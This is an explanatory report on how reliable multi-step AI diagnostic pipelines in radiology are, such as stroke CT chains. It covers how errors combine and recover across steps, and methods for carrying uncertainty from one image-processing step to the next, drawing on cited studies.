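# Reliability of Multi-Step AI Diagnostic Pipelines and How Clinicians Use Their Recommendations

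## Diagnostic pipelines made of several AI steps

Radiology, which uses images such as X-rays, ultrasound and computed tomography (CT) to diagnose disease and guide treatment, is the branch of medicine where AI has spread furthest. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, and according to Knowable Magazine roughly three-quarters were for radiology. Some do a single job, such as moving a scan with a possible brain bleed to the top of the reading list. Others process an image in several steps, and the clinician sees mainly the final result.

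A diagnostic pipeline, or chain, is a series of processing steps in which each step uses the output of an earlier one. Earlier steps are upstream and later ones downstream. A handover is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input. Chains raise two questions, which are how reliable the final result is and what a clinician should do when they cannot tell whether it is right. Researchers have studied the second question almost entirely with advice presented as a single output, so most of what their experiments suggest about chains is an inference.

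### From scan to recommendation

In a chest CT scan, for example, the scanner measures how much X-ray radiation gets through the body from many angles, and reconstruction turns those measurements into cross-sectional images. A quality check then assesses whether the patient moved and whether the scan covers the whole organ. Segmentation divides the image into parts, such as by tracing the outline of the lungs. Detection marks places inside the outline that may be abnormal, such as a small nodule. Measurement gives the nodule's diameter or volume, and classification puts it in a category, such as probably benign or suspicious. Software can then describe the finding in report text and suggest an action, such as a repeat scan in six months.

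Not every product contains all eight steps, but later steps generally depend on earlier ones. For example, if the segmentation leaves a strip of lung outside the outline, a detector that searches only inside the outline will miss any nodule in that strip, however good it is.

The first two steps are easy to overlook. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) describes how 26 hospitals installed stroke software. Technicians configured each site to send the software the reconstructions its manufacturer required, while the hospital's standard reconstructions went to the viewer, so the software and the clinician could be working from different versions of the same scan. Image quality also matters. When Maegerlein and colleagues tested automated stroke scoring in 152 patients, poor quality or a restricted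 field of view limited about 20% of scans, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Imaging in Emergency Settings*.

### Three kinds of chain

**A fixed cascade inside one product.** The manufacturer sets the steps and their order, and every scan goes through all of them. Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS, from a British company, is an example. It computes the Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS), which grades early stroke damage on a plain CT of the head. The score starts at 10 and drops by one for each brain region with signs of damage, so a low score means a large injury, as *Assessing the eligibility of Brainomix e-ASPECTS for acute stroke imaging* explains. In the clearance summary that the FDA (2025) released, Brainomix describes three core steps:

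1. The software isolates the brain and aligns it with a standard template.
2. It outlines 20 regions, ten on each side.
3. It computes numerical features of the tissue, applies a trained model to them and produces a heatmap that highlights the regions counting towards the score.

A bad alignment would shift the outlines, and the model would then grade the wrong tissue.

**Separate products joined by a hospital.** Steps in these pipelines are less tightly linked. Rapid, a platform from the US company iSchemaView, has a central unit that identifies the type of each incoming scan and picks the suitable module. The FDA's January 2024 summary lists those modules with separate clearance numbers. Some platforms also include other companies' software. Imaging Technology News' *Philips to Introduce Multi-vendor, Multi-modality Enterprise Solution* (2026) describes a Philips system that centrally manages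 third-party imaging applications. Separate clearances for the parts do not establish how well they work together.

Sometimes a person links one step to the next. An earlier version of e-ASPECTS showed no results until the user confirmed that the patient had a blocked artery, which clinicians normally establish from a different scan. Brainomix removed that requirement in the 2025 version, after tests that included patients without a blocked large artery.

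In some pipelines, a language-model agent plans its own steps, calls software tools and acts on the results. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that interprets an image, runs separate detection or segmentation models, looks up the patient's record and clinical guidance, and combines the evidence. Because the agent may take different steps for two patients with the same complaint, a tester cannot simply list the steps in advance and check each one.

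### The stroke CT chain

The review *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum* describes acute stroke as the most mature clinical use of AI. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery that feeds the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist may be able to pull the clot out through a catheter (thrombectomy), but the benefit shrinks with delay. So the team needs to know quickly whether there is a blockage, how much tissue has already died (the core), and how much is short of blood but still alive (the penumbra).

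Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Systems*, describe a hypothetical, fully automated version of this work-up. It uses seven AI agents: one sets the scan's priority, one checks image quality, three analyse three types of CT, one integrates the findings and one alerts the clinical team. The scenario illustrates what they call compound opacity, the added difficulty of understanding several opaque AI components that interact. It is not a test of a working system. Without the priority and quality steps, the chain looks like this:

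| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-damage score | Plain CT of the head | ASPECTS, from 0 to 10 | The score, which can be edited, with highlighted regions and a heatmap |
| Blocked-vessel detection | CT angiography (contrast dye shows the arteries) | A flag for a suspected blockage | A notification with a small preview; the full scan is in the viewer |
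| Core volume | CT perfusion (repeated images as the dye passes through the brain) | Volumes of core and of under-supplied tissue | Maps and volumes in millilitres |
| Integration | The three results above | A suggestion for or against thrombectomy | In the scenario, a preliminary recommendation |
| Alert | The suggestion | A message with an urgency level | Findings formatted for rapid review |

The first three steps run in parallel on different scans, and only the integration step combines their outputs. Each of the three can itself be a small cascade, as e-ASPECTS is.

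Perfusion software typically classifies tissue as core where blood flow is below 30% of normal, and as under-supplied where the dye arrives roughly six seconds late or more. *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran et al., 2026) gives the rule that the DEFUSE 3 trial used to select patients for late thrombectomy. The core had to be under 70 mL, the under-supplied volume more than 1.8 times the core, and the difference between the two more than 15 mL. A patient with a 65 mL core and 150 mL of under-supplied tissue would pass, but would fail if the software measured the core at 72 mL. Under the guideline, which was written for the American Heart Association, automated perfusion analysis "can be useful" in assessing patients for thrombectomy if it is immediately available, but is not required in the first six hours.

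The scenario differs most clearly from the cleared products in integration. The FDA's summary for Rapid describes perfusion analysis as an aid to selecting patients with a known blockage, and the physician does the integration, judging whether the patient meets the clinical requirements for thrombectomy.

Alerts also differ in timing. In the scenario the alert comes last, but current triage products send one as soon as they detect a single finding. Aidoc's BriefCase notifies clinicians of a suspected blocked vessel on CT angiography and includes a compressed preview image for information only. This description comes from a comparison table that the FDA (2026) released with the clearance of another product, Annalise Enterprise, which flags plain head CTs with signs of a recent stroke. Annalise can move a scan up the reading list but not down, and it does not point to any part of the image.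 Its maker warns that a missing flag does not rule out a stroke.

### What hospitals use in 2026

All three image-analysis steps of the stroke chain are in routine use. The 26 hospitals that Nagaratnam and colleagues followed had Brainomix modules for plain CT, angiography and perfusion, but mainly the six comprehensive stroke centres did perfusion scans, so the chain was usually shorter elsewhere. From January 2022, clinicians at these hospitals reviewed only 53.6% of ischaemic stroke patients with AI support. Nagaratnam and colleagues had no data on why the rest were reviewed without it, but suggest that staff at some hospitals had to send scans to the software by hand.

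The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at these hospitals, and from 1.6% to 2.6% at the other hospitals in England. This is encouraging, but the study was not randomised, and four of its authors work for Brainomix. The study assessed the software as a whole, so it cannot show which step helped or how often an error in one step reached the treatment decision.

Adoption has gone well beyond those sites. NHS England says that all 107 stroke centres in England use AI (*All 107 stroke centres in England using AI technology, says NHSE*, Digital Health). *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* reports that Viz.ai, a US product that detects blocked vessels, operates in more than 1,700 hospitals. In August 2026, the US health system OSF Healthcare announced that it would extend the Rapid platform to all 18 of its hospitals (*OSF Healthcare,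 RapidAI Expand Enterprise AI Partnership*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

Some trial evidence supports early alerts. In a trial of 243 thrombectomy patients at four centres, automated detection of blocked vessels combined with team messaging cut the time to the procedure by 11 minutes. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, which summarises that trial, also cites a study of brain-bleed alerts that found no improvement in radiologists' reporting speed.

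The use of AI to draft reports is also spreading, though the figures come from vendors. Rad AI projects that its reporting tools will reach 20% of the US radiology market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026).

The full chain, in which agents integrate the findings and propose treatment, is at a much earlier stage. Salehi and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that comprehensive multi-agent systems in radiology "remain largely in development". Fan and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and provisionally included 557 studies of medical agents. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert assessments. Companies already offer products despite this limited evidence. Imaging Technology News' *Jacobian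 Announces Update to Agentic AI Platform* (2026) describes a platform that connects applications and agents so that they build on one another, and its outputs include AI-drafted reports. Such an announcement is weak evidence of how many radiologists rely on such a chain for diagnosis.

### Measures of accuracy and uncertainty

Brainomix tested e-ASPECTS on 137 scans, region by region, against the consensus of three neuroradiologists. The software marked 69% of the damaged regions (its sensitivity) and correctly left 97% of the undamaged regions unmarked (its specificity). Sensitivity is higher for detecting blocked vessels on CT angiography, where *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care* reports 90 to 98% in clinical deployment.

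A radiologist looking at a marked region wants to know something else: how likely is it that this region really is damaged? The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are truly abnormal. It depends on prevalence, *p*, the share of all cases that are abnormal:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If 30% of the regions are damaged, the e-ASPECTS figures give a PPV of 91%. If only 5% are damaged, the same software has a PPV of 55%, and nearly half of its marks are false alarms. This matters for the requirement that Brainomix removed in 2025, because damaged regions are probably rarer among patients without a confirmed blockage. A mark on the image would then deserve less trust than it did before.

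Many models also attach a confidence to each output. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 suspected blockages, it is well calibrated at that level if 80 are real and overconfident if only 60 are.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data. In Salehi and colleagues' stroke scenario, the images contain motion blur, and extra training would not recover the detail lost to it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge. In the same scenario, the tool that grades the brain's backup blood supply was trained on data from a different population than the hospital's patients. Training it on more scans from patients like the hospital's would reduce that uncertainty, but a sharper image of this patient might not.

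When one AI step relies on the output of another, any uncertainty in that output carries through to the final result. This is called propagated uncertainty. For example, if a blurred scan makes an ASPECTS of 7 doubtful, a thrombectomy suggestion based on that score is also doubtful, even if the score was passed on without a warning.

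## How errors combine along a chain

Long chains look unreliable when the accuracies of their steps are multiplied together. Salehi and colleagues give the example of five AI agents working in sequence. If each agent is right 95% of the time, the whole workflow is right only about 77% of the time, because 0.95^5 ≈ 0.77. Error propagation is a common concern, and *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists it among 29 potential sources of bias in medical imaging AI.

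The multiplication is correct only under three assumptions: errors at different steps are independent, an error at any step makes the final result wrong because no later step can recover from it, and each step's published accuracy still holds when its input comes from other software. Real chains can do better than 77% if later steps recover from bad inputs, and worse if the published accuracies don't hold.

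### Independent errors

Two steps have independent errors if a mistake in one does not change the chance of a mistake in the other. Without independence, knowing that five steps are each 95% accurate gives only a range for the chance that all five are correct. If the errors never fall on the same patient, each step fails on a different 5% of patients, and all five steps are correct for 75% of patients. If the errors always fall on the same patients, the figure is 95%. The 77% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case. In general, for *n* steps with accuracy *a*, the chance that all of them are correct lies between 1 − *n*(1 − *a*) (or zero, if that is negative) and *a*.

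Errors at different steps probably coincide more often than they would by chance. If a patient moves during the scan, the blur can spoil the alignment, segmentation and measurement together. Models trained on similar data can also make the same mistakes, which is a particular concern with language models. At the same error rate per step, coinciding errors leave more patients with a fully correct chain than independent errors would. But they make it less useful to have one step check another, because the check tends to fail on the cases that need it.

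Kaestner, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report results for a two-step problem in *Disease detection and classification in temporal lobe epilepsy*. One model classified magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain by whether they showed the pattern of this epilepsy, and another by which side it was on. Both models were right for 69.6% of the patients, only the detection model for 13.9%, and only the side model for 11.6%.

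In total, detection was right in 83.5% of patients and the side was right in 81.2%. If the errors were independent, both would be right in 67.8% of patients, within a possible range of 64.7% to 81.2%. Both were actually right in 69.6%, so multiplying the two accuracies gives quite a good estimate here. The errors overlapped slightly more than chance would produce, with both models wrong in 4.9% of patients against an expected 3.1%. But both models read the scan itself, so these figures don't show what happens when one model's mistake becomes the other's input.

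### Recovery from a wrong input

The multiplication gives the chance that every step is right, but a radiologist mainly needs the final result to be right, and that can happen even when an earlier step is wrong. For example, if segmentation cuts a strip off the edge of the lung and the only nodule is in the middle, the detector can still find the nodule.

A simple formula allows for this:

p_k = p_(k−1) · b + (1 − p_(k−1)) · r

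Here p_k is the chance that the output of step *k* is right, *b* is a step's accuracy when its input is right, and *r* is its accuracy when its input is wrong. Starting from a good scan (p_0 = 1) with *b* = 0.95, the first step is right 95% of the time. If *r* = 0.30, the second is right 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 91.75% of the time. The table continues the calculation for three values of *r*:

| Chance of a right output after | No recovery (r = 0) | r = 0.30 | r = 0.60 |
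|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Step 2 | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Step 3 | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| Step 4 | 81% | 88% | 92% |
| Step 5 | 77% | 87% | 92% |

With no recovery, the formula reduces to the original multiplication, and reliability falls towards zero as the chain gets longer. Any recovery makes reliability level off at *r* / (1 − *b* + *r*), which is about 86% when *r* is 0.30. The values of *r* in the table are illustrations, not measurements. The formula also treats every output as either right or wrong. Errors in a measured quantity, such as a volume in millilitres, vary in size and need a different calculation (variance propagation).

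How far later steps can correct earlier errors depends largely on how the developers connect the steps. Helal, Al-Malki and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Machine Learning Model for Cervical Vertebra-Based Skeletal Maturity*, built software that estimates how far a young patient's skeleton has matured, which helps orthodontists time treatment. The software finds three neck vertebrae on an X-ray, assigns a growth phase (early, peak or late) and then chooses between the two stages in that phase. If the phase is wrong, the last step cannot correct it, because the correct stage is not among its options.

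A chain's accuracy can depend much more on its weakest step than on its number of steps. On 150 X-rays from an independent dataset, the chain got the phase right in 96.0% of cases and the final stage right in 79.3%. Wrong phases caused only 4 of the roughly 21 percentage points of error. The rest came from the last step, which was right on about 83% of the images that reached it with the correct phase. Even a perfect phase step would have raised the chain's accuracy only to around 83%.

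Other designs let later steps keep findings that an earlier step would have dropped. *Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) describes a pipeline that proposes possible lung nodules for human annotators to review. Two detectors search the same CT scan, and the candidates that both find go straight onto the final list. A candidate that only one detector finds goes to two classifiers, which estimate how likely it is to be malignant. If their average score is at least 0.10, the pipeline keeps the candidate but gives it a lower confidence. It also keeps candidates that score below 0.10, with the lowest confidence, if their detection scores are high enough.

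In a test set from China, about two-thirds of the nodules that these later stages kept were malignant, so a strict rule that both detectors must agree would have discarded cancers. But the later stages cannot recover a nodule that both detectors miss. The pipeline also rejects every candidate outside the lung outline, so it permanently loses any nodule that the outline wrongly excludes.

Some steps tolerate poor inputs without any special design. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) degraded chest X-rays and brain MRI scans with simulated noise or missing data, then reconstructed them with AI. They gave the reconstructed images to diagnostic models trained on the original images.

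They used two common measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random abnormal case than to a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. As the scans got worse, a standard measure of image quality fell by 9% for the X-rays and 26% for the MRI scans. The average AUC across 12 chest findings changed by only about 1%, and the Dice score for brain tumour outlines by at most about 3%. The AUC fell slightly more for findings that were already hard to detect, such as lung lesions, where it dropped from 0.79 to 0.77.

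Later steps cannot recover information that is no longer in the image. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a scan of a patient with a lesion, acquired at eight times the normal speed. The conventional reconstruction is obviously too poor for diagnosis, so the person reading the scan knows not to rely on it. The AI reconstruction looks good enough to use, but the lesion is missing.

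The same paper discusses a CT study in which three readers rated the quality of low-dose images with AI reconstruction slightly higher than that of standard images (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5). But the readers were significantly worse at detecting liver metastases on the low-dose images. The study changed both the radiation dose and the reconstruction method, so it cannot show which change made detection worse.

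### Accuracy measured on clean inputs

In the formula, *b* is a step's accuracy on correct inputs. Developers often measure it with inputs that experts prepared, such as hand-drawn outlines, but in a chain the step receives another model's outlines. Even an outline that most people would accept can differ from an expert's in ways that matter to the next model, and then 95% is too high.

The same mismatch affects training. *MediRound* (2025) presents a model that outlines structures over several rounds, each of which can refer to an earlier one. In training, the model always received the true outlines from earlier rounds, but in use it has only its own, so errors can build up. Its developers therefore added a component that checks each outline and corrects poor ones before passing them on.

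A subtler version arises when a second network trains on the outputs of a first. The first network's outlines are unusually good on the images it was trained on, so the second network's training data includes few of the kind of mistakes it will have to fix later. *Deep Learning Pipeline for Fully Automated Myocardial Infarct Segmentation* (2025) addressed this in a heart MRI pipeline by inserting artificial errors between the two networks, sometimes blanking out the whole outline. In terms of the formula, this was an attempt to raise *r*.

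A chain can also perform poorly even when each of its parts performs well. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) used about 2,400 records of real patients with abdominal pain. They split diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease, and tried eight language models on half of the cases. They then combined the best model for each task into one chain and ran it on the other half.

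That chain named the right disease in 67.7% of patients, while a top chain whose parts were not chosen this way reached 77.4%. It beat only two of the 25 other chains. The model it used for the final diagnosis had scored 78% when it did all three tasks itself, so the model's accuracy seems to have depended on working from its own earlier outputs. Newer language models would probably score higher, but choosing parts by their separate results could mislead in the same way.

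*Clinically credible MRI radiogenomics in adult-type diffuse gliomas*, which is about predicting a brain tumour's genetics from its appearance on MRI, treats segmentation, image alignment and even the software version as part of the model. If the pipeline in use differs from the one researchers evaluated, as it can when a hospital joins products from different companies, the published results don't describe its performance. Measuring that requires an end-to-end test of the new combination.

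### Expert and automatic segmentation compared

A direct way to measure inherited error is to run the same downstream step twice, once on an expert's output and once on the software's. Rolfsnes, Thangngat and colleagues (2023), in *Reconsidering Evaluation Practices in Modular Systems*, did this for prostate cancer on MRI. Their detector looks for tumours inside an outline of the prostate and separates clinically significant cancers from less serious ones. They trained it on 160 patients, with outlines drawn by radiologists. They then tested it on 40 others, using either the radiologists' outlines or those of two automatic networks:

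| Source of the prostate outline | Overlap with the experts' outline (Dice) | AUC, significant cancer | AUC, less serious cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| Better network (nnU-Net) | 97.1% | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| Weaker network (tU-Net) | 90.1% | 81.3% | 83.6% |

With the better network, the loss was only about one percentage point. Rolfsnes and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but it is smaller than the standard deviation of the estimates (around three points), and the test included only 40 patients. With the weaker network, the loss was six to eight points, even though its outlines had a 90% overlap with the experts'.

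The AUC also makes this system look better than it is. A tumour counted as found if the software's outline of it had a Dice score of at least 10%, and the average Dice score for significant cancers was only 15%, even when the software used the experts' prostate outlines.

Results from other studies of this kind differ widely. *Comparative analysis of deep learning and radiomic signatures for overall survival prediction* evaluates models that predict how long patients with a recurrent brain tumour will live, using numerical features measured inside the tumour outline. The mean AUC was 0.66 with manual outlines but 0.47, no better than guessing, with automatic ones. Using only the most robust features raised these figures to 0.70 and 0.55, which left most of the gap.

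At the other extreme, *A Unified Framework for the Detection and Classification of Fatty Pancreas* (2026) reports almost no loss of accuracy on ultrasound images from 107 patients. One classifier was right in 92.6% of cases with expert outlines and 92.5% with automatic ones, even though the automatic outlines had Dice scores of only about 0.7. This is probably because the classifier compares the texture of the pancreas with that of nearby fat, and shifting a boundary changes this comparison little.

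That result is probably too optimistic, because the researchers generated outlines for all 107 patients, including many whose images they had used to train the segmentation models. When they retrained those models five times, the same classifier averaged 89.6%, which suggests a loss nearer three points. In kidney cancer, *Application of adaptive deep learning-based automatic segmentation in radiomics model* found that automatic outlines gave comparable or slightly better tumour grading than manual ones, perhaps because software draws boundaries more consistently than people do.

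The damage from an upstream error depends on whether the next step relies on the part that is wrong, not just on the overall quality of the upstream output. Pancreas segmentations with a Dice score of 0.7 did little harm to the next step, while prostate segmentations with a score of 0.9 did noticeable harm.

An extra step in a chain adds a chance of error, but it can also make the next task easier. *3D Segment Anything Model with Visual Mamba for Diagnosing Placenta Accreta Spectrum* (2026) compares six methods that first outline the relevant area on MRI and then diagnose a condition in which the placenta attaches too deeply. The method with the worst outlines (Dice score 0.495) had the lowest diagnostic accuracy, 66.7%, and the one with the best outlines (0.728) had the highest, 83.3%. The best method that diagnosed without outlining first reached 70.0%, lower than five of the six two-step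 methods.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

All of this still treats reliability as a single number. Screening shows why that is not enough. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are ill. Step one has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Step two sees only the patients whom step one flagged, and has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. On average:

| | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity so far |
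|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step one | 9.5 | 99 | 9% | 95% |
| After step two | 8.55 | 9.9 | 46% | 85.5% |

The second step makes a flag about five times as trustworthy, but the chain now misses about 15% of the ill patients instead of 5%. Whether the chain is more reliable overall depends on whether false alarms or missed cases matter more.

The chain gives the right final answer for 98.9% of patients, although each of its two steps is right only about 90% of the time. Multiplying the steps' accuracies would give 81%, which is wrong because not every error changes the final answer. An ill patient is missed if either step fails, but a healthy patient gets a false alarm only if both do, and nearly all the patients are healthy. Even so, 98.9% is not impressive, since a program that called everyone healthy would be right for 99% of patients.

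The example assumes that the steps' errors are independent among ill patients and among healthy ones. That may be optimistic, because both models may well misclassify the same shadow as a tumour. If step two cleared only half of the healthy patients flagged by step one, instead of 90%, the predictive value would fall from 46% to about 15%.

*A geometric-to-neural cascade for cerebral microbleed detection in susceptibility-weighted MRI* describes the same trade-off in software that searches for tiny bleeds in the brain. The first classifier flagged 733 of 787 bleeds, along with 1,157 false alarms. The second classifier cut the false alarms to 269 but also discarded 173 real bleeds. From these counts, the positive predictive value rose from 39% to 68% while sensitivity fell from 93% to 71%. Overall accuracy improved from 89% to 96%, even though the number of missed bleeds quadrupled.

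The loss of sensitivity can be much smaller. *AI-driven opportunistic screening for carotid atheroma calcification on dental radiographs* describes searching dental X-rays for calcium deposits in the neck arteries. Putting a classifier before the detection step raised the predictive value from 48% to 93% and lowered sensitivity only from 97% to 93%. The gain came partly from removing normal images before the detector could raise false alarms on them, so it may differ where the condition is rarer or more common.

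Accuracy also doesn't measure how large the errors are. The skeletal maturity chain's 79.3% accuracy looks less worrying given that 98.7% of its results were within one stage of the correct one. But even a small error can change treatment, as with the core volume in the earlier stroke example.

Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. In the X-ray experiments by Wohlrapp and colleagues, reconstruction barely changed the average AUC, but it significantly widened the gap in error rates between men and women in 8 of 36 combinations of finding and reconstruction model. Some of the changes in the study were about five percentage points of sensitivity or specificity.

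Two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that one may fail on a recognisable type of case and the other at random. A radiologist who knows that a chain often fails on blurred scans can check those scans more carefully, but if the failures are random, every result needs the same scrutiny. Rabanser and colleagues also tested 15 models as general-purpose agents and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes behaving the same way on repeated runs.

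## Carrying uncertainty from one image-processing step to the next

An uncertain output from one step does less harm if the next step also receives a measure of that uncertainty, but most steps do not supply one. According to the survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), segmentation software has traditionally given a single outline of each structure. Reconstruction software usually gives a single image.

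Researchers have tried two main ways to carry uncertainty from one step to the next. One passes along a map of the uncertainty with the output. The other passes along many plausible versions of the output and runs the next step on each. Both can preserve uncertainty that would otherwise be lost, but neither reliably detects errors that an earlier model makes with high confidence.

### What a single best estimate leaves out

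A detector gives each possible finding a continuous score. Most systems then apply a threshold and report everything above it as present, as the radiology software company Harrison.ai explains in *Uncertainty and confidence in medical imaging AI*. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the detector is well calibrated. The system omits a finding scored at 49%. It reports findings scored at 51% and 99% in the same way, although about half of those at 51% are false alarms, compared with only one in a hundred at 99%.

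Suppose one step flags two findings, one with a 51% probability of being real and the other with a 99% probability. A later step examines the same spots on another scan, and each time gets a result that is four times as likely if the finding is false as if it is real. If the two scans provide independent evidence, the new result lowers the first probability to 21% but the second only to 96%. The later step can then drop the first finding and keep the second, but only if it received the probabilities rather than two identical flags.

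Measurements lose information in the same way. Under the thrombectomy rule described earlier, the dead core of a stroke must be smaller than 70 mL. Perfusion software might report 65 mL for two patients, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical error) of 2 mL for one and 10 mL for the other. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true core is over the limit is below 1% for the first patient and 31% for the second. If the software passes on only "65 mL", both patients look equally eligible. Even if it includes a margin of error, a later step can drop it, for example when a language model turns the result into text.

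### Uncertainty maps as an extra input

Mehta, Christinck and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating Uncertainty Across Cascaded Medical Imaging Tasks for Improved Deep Learning Inference*, tested the first remedy in three pipelines, each made of two neural networks:

| Disease | First network | Second network | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | Outlines lesions on brain MRI | Outlines them again, with the first attempt as a guide | 1,073 patients |
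| Brain tumour | Creates a missing type of MRI scan from three other types | Outlines the parts of the tumour | 285 patients for development, 66 for testing |
| Alzheimer's disease | Outlines the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in the disease | Predicts the patient's scores on two cognitive tests | 135 scans for the first network, 865 for the second |

The method works as follows:

1. The first network produces several slightly different outputs for the same scan.
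2. Software computes the average output at each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) and how much the outputs vary there.
3. The second network receives the original scan, the average output and the map of the variation.
4. During training, the second network learns how far to rely on the first network's output where the variation is high.

The two networks have to be trained on different scans, because the first network's outputs vary too little on the scans it was trained on. In the multiple sclerosis pipeline, Mehta and colleagues trained each network on a separate 40% of the data and kept the remaining 20% for testing.

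The study compared three ways of getting different outputs from one scan. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of a single network, differently on each of 20 runs. A deep ensemble is five networks trained from different random starting settings. A dropout ensemble combines the two and gives 100 outputs.

They also used three measures of uncertainty: the variance of the outputs, entropy, and mutual information. Entropy is highest when the average output is evenly split between the options. Mutual information is the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between the outputs. For example, if every run gives a voxel a 50% chance of being a lesion, the entropy is high but the mutual information is zero. If half of the runs give 0% and the other half 100%, both are high.

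Giving the second network the first one's average output improved its results by 0.5–4% over using the scan alone. Mehta and colleagues report that adding uncertainty improved them by about 1–5% more, though elsewhere in the paper they give 2–12%. Variance was the most useful single measure of uncertainty, but using all three measures together worked best. Mehta and colleagues did not test whether the gain was statistically significant for the multiple sclerosis pipeline, because a single training run took about four days.

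These gains are modest, and replacing dropout with an ensemble improved results by a similar 1–5% even when the second network received no uncertainty. But a small average gain can include important corrections. In one tumour case, the first network created a bright spot inside a ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities. Without the uncertainty map, the second network labelled the spot as swollen tissue, which cannot occur there. It avoided this mistake when it received the map, which showed high uncertainty at that spot.

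A map shows where the uncertainty is, which a single number for the whole scan does not. In *GRC-ProbNet*, Shah, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked at how much this matters in a pipeline that diagnoses heart disease. Five networks outline seven structures on a CT scan of the heart, such as the left ventricle and the aorta. The pipeline then computes 770 numerical features of these structures, and a classifier uses them to make the diagnosis. Shah and colleagues added measures of uncertainty to these features, either as one number for the whole scan or as one number per structure. Without the uncertainty measures, the AUC was 91.3%.

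| Uncertainty added | AUC, one number per scan | AUC, one number per structure |
|---|---|---|
| Total (entropy) | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| Disagreement between the five networks | 85.8% | 92.9% |
| What remains after subtracting the disagreement | 91.3% | 89.4% |

For the first two measures, separate numbers improved the results while a single number made them worse, possibly because doubt about the aorta means something different from doubt about the ventricle. The third measure showed the opposite pattern. The study used only 40 patients, and the AUC varied between test runs with a standard deviation of 8 to 13 percentage points, so the differences may be due to chance.

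Shah and colleagues also found that disagreement between the segmentation networks gave the highest AUC for diagnosis, even though it matched segmentation errors less closely than any other uncertainty measure. Entropy matched the errors most closely. They suggest that blurred boundaries raise entropy in both healthy and diseased hearts, while the networks disagree more about diseased structures. The segmentation networks were trained only on healthy hearts, which fits this explanation. The classifier may therefore be using uncertainty as a sign of disease rather than as a sign that its input is unreliable.

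### Running the next step on many plausible inputs

An uncertainty map can improve the next step's answer without showing how uncertain that answer is. In *Propagation and Attribution of Uncertainty in Medical Imaging Pipelines*, Feiner, Menten and colleagues (2023) also point out that when a network receives the map as an ordinary input, it is impossible to tell how much of the final uncertainty came from earlier steps. They propose Monte Carlo propagation instead, which uses random samples to carry uncertainty through the pipeline.

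They applied it to MRI. A scanner can finish sooner if it collects only part of the usual raw data, and a reconstruction model then fills in the rest. Twofold acceleration means using about half of the data. The method has four steps:

1. From the raw data *z*, the reconstruction model estimates an average image and a variance for each pixel.
2. Software draws *T* plausible images from this distribution. Feiner and colleagues used 256 when testing.
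3. The downstream model analyses each image *x_t* separately. It gives a prediction *ŷ_t* and its own estimate of the variance, *Δ_t*.
4. Software combines the results into one prediction with one joint uncertainty.

In mathematical terms, the method approximates this integral:

p(y|z) = ∫ p(y|x) p(x|z) dx

Here p(x|z) is the probability of an image given the raw data, and p(y|x) is the probability of a final result given that image. The integral averages p(y|x) over all possible images, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

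If the final result is a number, such as a volume, its variance is approximately:

Var[y] ≈ (1/(T − 1)) Σ (ŷ_t − ȳ)² + (1/T) Σ Δ_t

where ȳ is the average prediction. The first term measures how much the prediction changes from one plausible image to another, which is the propagated uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty that the downstream model reports when it analyses a single image.

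In one experiment, the downstream model estimated brain volume. At twofold acceleration, the propagated standard deviation was 22.0 ml and the joint standard deviation was 64.2 ml. Propagated uncertainty therefore accounted for about 12% of the joint variance (22.0² / 64.2²), and most of the uncertainty arose downstream. Removing the propagated part completely would have reduced the joint standard deviation only to about 60 ml. A developer who wanted more reliable volume estimates would do better to start with the downstream model.

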